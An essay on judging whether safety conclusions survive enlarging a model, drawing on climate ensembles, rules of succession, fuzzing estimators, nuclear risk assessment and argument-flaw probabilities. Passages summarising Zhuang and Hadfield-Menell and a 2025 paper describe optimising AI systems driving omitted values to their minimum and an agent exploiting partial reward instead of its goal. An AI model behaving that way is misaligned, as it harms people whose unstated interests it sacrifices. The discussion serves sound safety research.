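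The Atlantic circulation survived in 34 models, but these should count as far fewer than 34 independent results. Baker and colleagues' argument from the ocean's fixed volume depends less on the number of models.

All the models in a nested series belong to one family, because each is built directly from the one before. Even a measured effective number of independent models would overstate how independent they are with respect to omitted variables, because it is calculated from their errors in reproducing the past, when some of those variables had no effect.

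### Parker and Lloyd on climate forecasts

The philosopher Wendy Parker asked in 2011 what follows when climate models agree on a forecast. Agreement would make the forecast likely to be true if scientists had good reason to think at least one of the models was right about it. She considered two possible reasons. The models might have a good record with similar forecasts, or their designers might have chosen them to cover the range of plausible ways to represent the climate.

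Parker found neither argument convincing for the models of the time. Forecasts of climate decades ahead, under unprecedented conditions, had no comparable record, and the sets of models were "ensembles of opportunity", made up of whatever the modelling centres had built. She also did not think agreement should greatly increase scientists' confidence. For that, the models would have to be much more likely to agree on a true forecast than on a false one, and shared errors make agreement on a false one more likely. She concluded that agreement alone added little, which leaves open the possibility of strong evidence from other sources.

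Elisabeth Lloyd has defended a more favourable view. In 2010 she pointed to 14 climate models that all included rising greenhouse gases as a main cause of warming but differed in other ways. She argued that their agreement, together with other evidence, supports the conclusion that these gases cause warming in the real world. In 2015 she called this kind of reasoning "model robustness". Besides a shared output, it requires a shared cause, varied assumptions that each have their own observational support, and a result that matches what scientists have observed.

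Lloyd also proposed a test of independence, in which each model's result should support the hypothesis equally strongly whether or not we know the other results. Schupbach objects that even good evidence usually fails this test. For example, after seeing several kinds of pollen move, Brown learned less from the next kind than he would have if it had been the first. The objection counts against Lloyd's test, but her argument about greenhouse gases doesn't depend on that test.

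Parker and Lloyd are both persuasive, largely because they discuss different claims. Lloyd's main example is a cause that acted throughout the twentieth century, so scientists can compare the models' results with measured warming and check many of the parts separately. Parker discusses forecasts that nobody can check yet. A safety conclusion about an AI system that has not been deployed is closer to Parker's case.

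## How many unchanged results are enough

If nobody can yet check a forecast against events, modellers have to decide how many times a conclusion must survive enlarging the model before they stop enlarging it. Leamer discussed this as the "horizon problem" in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*. A researcher who studies fertiliser and crop yields without running an experiment has to allow for light, then for rainfall, temperature, soil depth and soil grade, and the list never ends.

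Leamer thought he could make the list long enough to feel as safe as someone who had run an experiment. The exact stopping point would be arbitrary, but he expected conclusions not to depend on it "if the horizon is wide enough". He offered no proof and admitted that there is "no formal way to know what inferential monsters lurk" beyond the horizon.

Statistical tests give little help. Some detect only one particular fault, such as errors that are correlated from year to year, so the researcher must already have thought of it. Others check only whether the model fits, and with enough data they reject every model, because none is exactly true. Leamer suggested studying the anomalies in the data. He also advised researchers to consider, before they see any results, what they would do if their main estimate had the wrong sign, and to include from the start any missing variable this brings to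 mind. Engineers could do the same with a safety proof by supposing that the harm has happened anyway and listing the most likely explanations.

### What an unchanged result is worth

Suppose there may be a harmful omitted variable, meaning one that would reverse the conclusion if the modellers added it. If it exists, each widening has a chance *q* of including it, whatever the earlier widenings contained. The conclusion then survives *n* widenings with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If no such variable exists, the conclusion is certain to survive. By Bayes's rule,

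odds after *n* unchanged results = odds before × (1 − *q*)ⁿ

The next table shows the number that multiplies the odds:

| Chance *q* | After 5 results | After 20 results | After 100 results | Results needed to divide the odds by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.0008 | Almost 0 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.00003 | 29 |
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 149 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No number is enough |

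Five unchanged results reduce an initial 50 per cent probability of a harmful omitted variable to 14 per cent when *q* is 0.3, but only to 47 per cent when *q* is 0.02.

Modellers seldom know *q*, and using an average value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the harmful variable is equally likely to be easy to think of, with a *q* of 0.3, or hard, with a *q* of 0.02. The average *q* is 0.16, which suggests that 20 unchanged results multiply the odds by 0.03. The correct figure is the average of the two multipliers, 0.0008 and 0.67, which is about 0.33. The first few results nearly rule out the easy variable, but the rest are weak evidence against the hard one. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the team would never add the variable, the multiplier cannot fall below 0.1 however long the team continues. The dam engineers were adding only water and machinery, so their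 *q* for people's decisions about where to build was close to zero.

The formula also assumes that a reversal appears as soon as the variable is in the model. But a team may describe the variable's behaviour wrongly, or the variable may matter only in combination with another that is still missing. If a widening has a 10 per cent chance of including the variable and a 50 per cent chance of then representing it well enough to reveal the reversal, *q* is 0.05.

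### Predicting the next ten results

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to predict the next result from a run of earlier ones. His rule of succession needs no estimate of *q*. It supposes that every widening has the same unknown chance of causing a reversal, independently of the others, and that all values of this chance between 0 and 1 are equally likely at first. The probability of *n* unchanged results in a row is then 1/(*n* + 1), which is the average of (1 − *x*)ⁿ over all values of *x* from 0 to 1. After *n* unchanged results, the probability that the next *m* will also be unchanged is

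(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After ten unchanged results, the chance of at least one reversal in the next ten is therefore 1 − 11/21 = 10/21, or about 48 per cent. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes 189 unchanged results in total.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recounts Laplace's own example, in which he put the chance that the sun would fail to rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215, which corresponds to about 5,000 years of sunrises. Taking the observed frequency at face value is worse, because it assigns zero probability to a reversal after a single unchanged result. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) contrasts that approach with Laplace's rule and Harold Jeffreys's rule, neither of which ever reaches certainty. Jeffreys gave more initial weight to chances near 0 and 1 than Laplace did.

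The biologist J. B. S. Haldane made a larger change in 1932, as *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) explains. He gave separate weight to the possibility that there are no exceptions at all. If that possibility starts with a probability of one half, the chance that the next result is an exception falls to 1/(*n* + 2)², compared with 1/(*n* + 2) under Laplace's rule. The choice of starting point makes an enormous difference:

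| Initial belief about the chance of a reversal | Chance of a reversal in the next 10, after 10 unchanged | Unchanged results needed to bring this to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely (Laplace) | 48% | 189 |
| More weight near 0 and 1 (Jeffreys) | 29% | 93 |
| An even chance that it is exactly zero (Haldane) | 4% | 9 |

So 189 is not a suitable target. Laplace's starting point implies that half of all widenings will overturn the conclusion, which is too pessimistic for a model that engineers understand well. Haldane's suits a proposed law of nature, which may have no exceptions. Applied to a safety conclusion, it assumes from the start an even chance that no widening could overturn the conclusion, which is most of what the test is supposed to establish.

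*A Natural Law of Succession* notes that critics have accused Laplace's rule of giving new events both too much and too little probability. It adds that Laplace knew his sunrise calculation ignored celestial mechanics. Anyone who understands why the sun rises has much better evidence than a count of mornings, and modellers who can prove a general result likewise have better evidence than a count of unchanged results.

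### Kinds that have appeared only once

Software testers also have to decide when to stop. In fuzzing, a tool runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for failures. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes a company whose fuzzer was used to certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not state how much fuzzing was enough, and individual researchers decided mostly from experience. Böhme proposed borrowing ecologists' methods for estimating how many species they have not yet found.

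If *n* observations include *f*₁ kinds that appeared exactly once, the chance that the next observation belongs to a new kind is about *f*₁/*n*. This basic estimate dates from 1953, and *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) credits it to I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Many kinds seen only once suggest that there are many more to find.

Suppose a team has widened a dam model 20 times without reversing its safety conclusion. Seven additions concerned the weather, five the machinery, two the power supply, two mistakes by staff, and one each earthquakes, landslides, sabotage and changes in the law. Four kinds have appeared only once, so the chance that the next addition will be of a new kind is about 4/20, or 20 per cent. If we count any addition that causes a reversal as a new kind, 20 per cent is also an upper limit on the estimated chance of a reversal next time. *STADS* (2018), which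 sets out the method in full, uses the inverse of the chance of a new kind as the expected wait for one, here five additions.

Böhme also estimates the number of kinds still unseen as *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₂ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly twice. For the dam this is 16/4 = 4. By his other formulas, another 20 additions should uncover about two and a half of these and reduce the chance of a new kind to 7 per cent.

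These figures are much less reliable for 20 widenings than for a fuzzer's millions of inputs. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* shows that the average squared error of the basic estimate can be as large as about 0.61/*n*, where *n* is the number of observations. With 20 observations, the typical error can therefore reach 17 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate itself. With a million, it is less than a tenth of a point.

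When the true chance is tiny, an error of even a small fraction of a percentage point can be large in proportion. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports a proof that no method can estimate the unseen share consistently, in this proportional sense, without assumptions about how common the various kinds are. Böhme answers similar worries about software partly on empirical grounds, arguing that typical programs don't have a branch that almost no input reaches, though a programmer can easily write one. Nobody has comparable evidence about the variables missing from world models.

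A more basic problem is that the method assumes independent draws from a fixed pool. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, point out that many fuzzers adapt as they run, so the chance of finding a given error rises during the search. They developed estimators to correct for this. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) deals with another violation of the assumptions, the dependence between parts of a program. Ignoring this dependence makes the remaining risk look too high, so testers waste time but do not become overconfident.

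With widenings, the estimate can easily be too low instead. If the dam team had made ten additions about the weather and ten about machinery, no kind would have appeared only once, so the estimated chance of a new kind would be zero. The estimate describes how often this team thinks of something new, which may have little to do with how many things could flood the town.

Böhme adds that such statistics cover only failures the tester can recognise. A fuzzer may find a way for an intruder to gain extra privileges but not report it because the program didn't crash. The dam engineers similarly overlooked the drier meadow.

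### Why the next variable is not a random draw

When modellers choose what to add, the easiest choice is what they already know how to model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) lists effects that analysts leave out because no method exists for analysing them, because including them would take too many resources, or because analysts believe they are negligible. It also lists effects that nobody has recognised or agreed how to handle, such as those of ageing equipment and of how a plant is organised. Each round of widening adds mainly the easier effects, so the remaining variables are harder to add than the ones the team has already tried.

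On the other hand, modellers also try to start with the variables they expect to matter most, as Altonji and his co-authors said of control variables, so the remaining variables should matter less. This argument is persuasive when modellers have good reasons for their expectations, but wishes can influence expectations too. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) warns that people who hope for a particular answer tend to build models that give it, and that this probably affects both those who want to show that something is safe and those who want to show that it is dangerous.

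An AI system that optimises adds a further difficulty, because its behaviour affects which omissions matter. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. If the optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the machine could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one in its objective.

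Their example is a system that recommends content online. The person values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. The machine's objective includes only the first two. In the next table, the starting values are invented, no attribute can fall below zero, and the machine treats the two attributes in each pair equally:

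| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Machine's objective | Person's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The person gains from every step up to the third row, so someone who had tested only that far would have seen nothing wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss has no limit, roughly, when gains in some attributes cannot make up for ever larger losses in another and the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

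A slightly wrong objective can have severe effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose reward function rewards reaching the real goal but also gives a little credit for reaching a useful intermediate stage. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1,000 points but is followed by about 1,000 steps that earn nothing, while waiting at the intermediate stage earns 50 points a step. Pursuing the goal averages about one point a step, so the agent waits at the intermediate stage forever.

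These results concern what is missing from an objective, so they apply most directly to harms that the safety specification leaves out. They also depend on competition for resources. A dam controller cannot use up snow to improve its score, so leaving snow out of the model does not create an incentive to deplete it. But when an omitted quantity does compete with something the system is rewarded for, unchanged results with a weak optimiser are poor evidence about a stronger one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose letting the person revise the objective at regular intervals, which in their model can work even under adversarial assumptions.

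### When the remaining error is predictable

Engineers who simulate water or air divide space into a grid and calculate values only at its points. They often repeat the calculation on finer grids until the answer stops changing. This resembles repeated widening, but for many grid methods a theorem gives the rate at which the error shrinks. With a second-order method, for example, halving the spacing divides the error by about four once the grid is fine enough, so the remaining error is about a third of the last change.

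The perimeter of a regular polygon drawn inside a circle follows the same rule. If the circle has a diameter of 1, the true answer is π:

| Sides | Perimeter | Change | Estimated remainder | Perimeter plus remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.0000 | – | – | – |
| 12 | 3.1058 | 0.1058 | 0.0353 | 3.1411 |
| 24 | 3.1326 | 0.0268 | 0.0089 | 3.1416 |

Two changes are enough here because we know the error shrinks by a factor of about four, and we can check this by comparing the changes. The convergent supply-chain series allowed a similar calculation. The dam models did not, because no theorem connects the effect of jammed gates to the effect of the next addition to the model, even though the flood risks in the first three models (0.4, 0.5 and 0.55 in 1,000) also seemed to be converging.

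Finer grids all approximate the same equations, so their results approach a definite answer. Widening the modeled system changes the equations. For example, refining the grid of a flood simulation that omits new houses only brings its result closer to the flood risk of a town where nobody builds.

Ord and colleagues note that the version of an equation solved on a grid is sometimes a poor substitute for the original, and that analysts often can't rule out errors between the grid points or say how large they are. Engineers can still detect some of these problems, because changes in the result then fail to shrink at the predicted rate as they refine the grid, but there is no predicted rate for widening the modeled system.

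### The cost of a larger model

In *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022) found that adding to a model usually makes its results less precise when there are no data to calibrate it. They generated more than two million artificial models and measured how many parameters noticeably influenced each result and how many of them interacted at once. The range of results was generally wider when more parameters were influential and more of them interacted, although some larger models were no more uncertain than smaller ones.

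The product of independent quantities varies more, relative to its average, as more quantities are multiplied. If each quantity has a standard deviation of 30 per cent of its average, the product's standard deviation is 54 per cent of its average with three quantities and 82 per cent with six.

Puy and colleagues found the same tendency in practical models. One model follows radioactive material from a waste store through a protective buffer and the surrounding rock to people's drinking water. The number of influential parameters rises from one to six along this path, and the uncertainty increases most where the material enters the rock. They therefore suggest that regulators limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer instead of the dose that people receive. Such a limit is easier to verify, but setting one that protects people still requires judging what the rock will do, so the choice of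 limit still depends on that uncertain judgment. In models of Covid-19, adding vaccination hardly affected the uncertainty, but adding a choice of vaccination strategies made the later course of the epidemic much more uncertain.

The larger model's extra uncertainty may be real, in which case the smaller model looked precise only because it left out the uncertain quantities or fixed their values. The larger model may then exceed a safety limit that applies to the upper end of the range, even though the central estimate is unchanged. This is a genuine reversal if the added uncertainty is real, but a false alarm if the modellers guessed the ranges and made them too wide.

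Size also makes a model harder to check. A proper analysis of its uncertainty can take thousands of runs, which is impractical if each run takes days. Puy and colleagues suspect that some detailed models have a reputation for accuracy partly because their size makes it hard to show that they are wrong. They add that large models carry more authority with policymakers, which tempts modellers to keep adding detail.

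Another widening eventually costs more than it is worth, but this may happen long before the conclusion is secure. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the model omits a harmful variable, finding it would prevent a loss of £10 million, and each widening costs £50,000. Let *q* be the chance that a widening finds the variable if there is one. If *q* is 0.3, the first widening is worth 0.2 × 0.3 × £10 million = £600,000, and it is worth continuing until eight widenings have left the conclusion unchanged. The chance of a harmful omitted variable is then 1.4 per cent. If *q* is 0.02, even the first widening is not worth doing, because its value is only £40,000, and the chance of a harmful omitted variable remains 20 per cent.

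### Allowing for what nobody has modelled

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which lists the sequences of failures that could cause an accident and adds up their probabilities. In their guide, Drouin and colleagues define "completeness uncertainty" as uncertainty about contributors to risk that the assessment leaves out, and divide it into known and unknown omissions. For a known omission, such as earthquakes left out of a plant's older assessment, analysts can either extend the model or calculate a pessimistic bound to show that the effect is too small to matter. They cannot calculate a bound for something they have not thought of, so under the guide, they rely on other protections for unknown omissions, including safety margins.

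*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) uses past accidents to estimate how large such margins should be. Its best-documented case is the Space Shuttle. A later NASA analysis put the chance of losing the crew on the first flight at about 1 in 12. One early study had put it at 1 in 35, and another at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Benjamin and colleagues then recalculated the risk without what engineers had learned from the Challenger and Columbia disasters. They found that just before Challenger's last flight, the real risk was about five times what a detailed assessment of the known risks would have shown.

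For nuclear reactors, they compared three accidents with melted cores in about 15,000 reactor-years with the rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years that a major American study predicted in 1975. The observed rate was four times as high, or ten times as high if only the first 4,000 reactor-years count. This comparison is rougher because Chernobyl was a Soviet design that the American study did not cover, and because Fukushima is counted as one accident even though three reactors melted there.

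Their suggested margin for unknown risks is zero for a system that has had at least 125 flights or similar uses and whose failure rate has levelled off. It rises to nine times the known risk for new technology built under extreme time pressure. A typical margin for a new system built in a hurry is four times the known risk. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the known risks could then be at most 0.2 in 1,000, so the first dam model, at 0.4 in 1,000, would have failed.

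This is a sensible use of history, and it provides a number, which the widenings alone do not. But most of the data come from rockets, and engineers have no comparable record for AI systems that control infrastructure.

The 125 flights are also a different kind of evidence from 125 widenings, because a real flight exposes the vehicle to everything present that day, whether or not anybody has thought of it. For the launch systems they studied, Benjamin and colleagues found that the chance of a loss typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed the cause of each failure after it occurred.

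A record of safe operation also has limits. Dalrymple and colleagues consider an autonomous car that has driven a million miles without needing its test driver. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability of this is about 63 per cent. But conditions may change, because other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

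### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues take a more general approach that covers mistakes of every kind, including omitted variables. A report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion really gives that chance on the condition that its argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* is the event that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

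Suppose a paper reports a risk of one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the disaster happens if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the overall risk about a thousand times the reported figure. One chance in a thousand of a flaw is generous to the argument, since Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 and 10 papers in every 1,000 would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

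Some models give wrong answers because they omit a variable. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. A careful colleague could have caught that omission. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old left out heat from radioactivity, which nobody could have added because it had not yet been discovered.

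The formula also matters at less extreme levels. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the first dam model is seriously flawed, and a flawed model would mean a 2 per cent yearly chance of flooding a home, that possibility alone contributes a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. The remaining risk brings the total to about 1.4 in 1,000, which is over the limit.

Ord and colleagues argue that when the reported risk is extremely small, almost any other figure is higher, so a flaw in the argument is more likely to have understated the risk than overstated it. But nobody knows the chance of disaster if the argument fails, and they admit that this is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. Their method is therefore better for exposing overconfidence than for producing a final number.

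It also shows how further work can reduce the risk. A second argument helps to the extent that it can still hold when the first fails. Ord and colleagues praise a study of whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a dangerous black hole. The study argued first that any such black hole would evaporate. If it did not, it should at least be unable to lose its electric charge, and cosmic rays would then already have produced harmful ones. If that was wrong too, the survival of very dense stars showed that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly could not exist.

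A widened model offers much less of this protection because it keeps most of the first model's assumptions. At the dam, a more independent check would have been to look at what happened to towns below other dams after floods became rare. Such records might have shown people moving onto the dry land, even if no engineer had thought to include this in a model.
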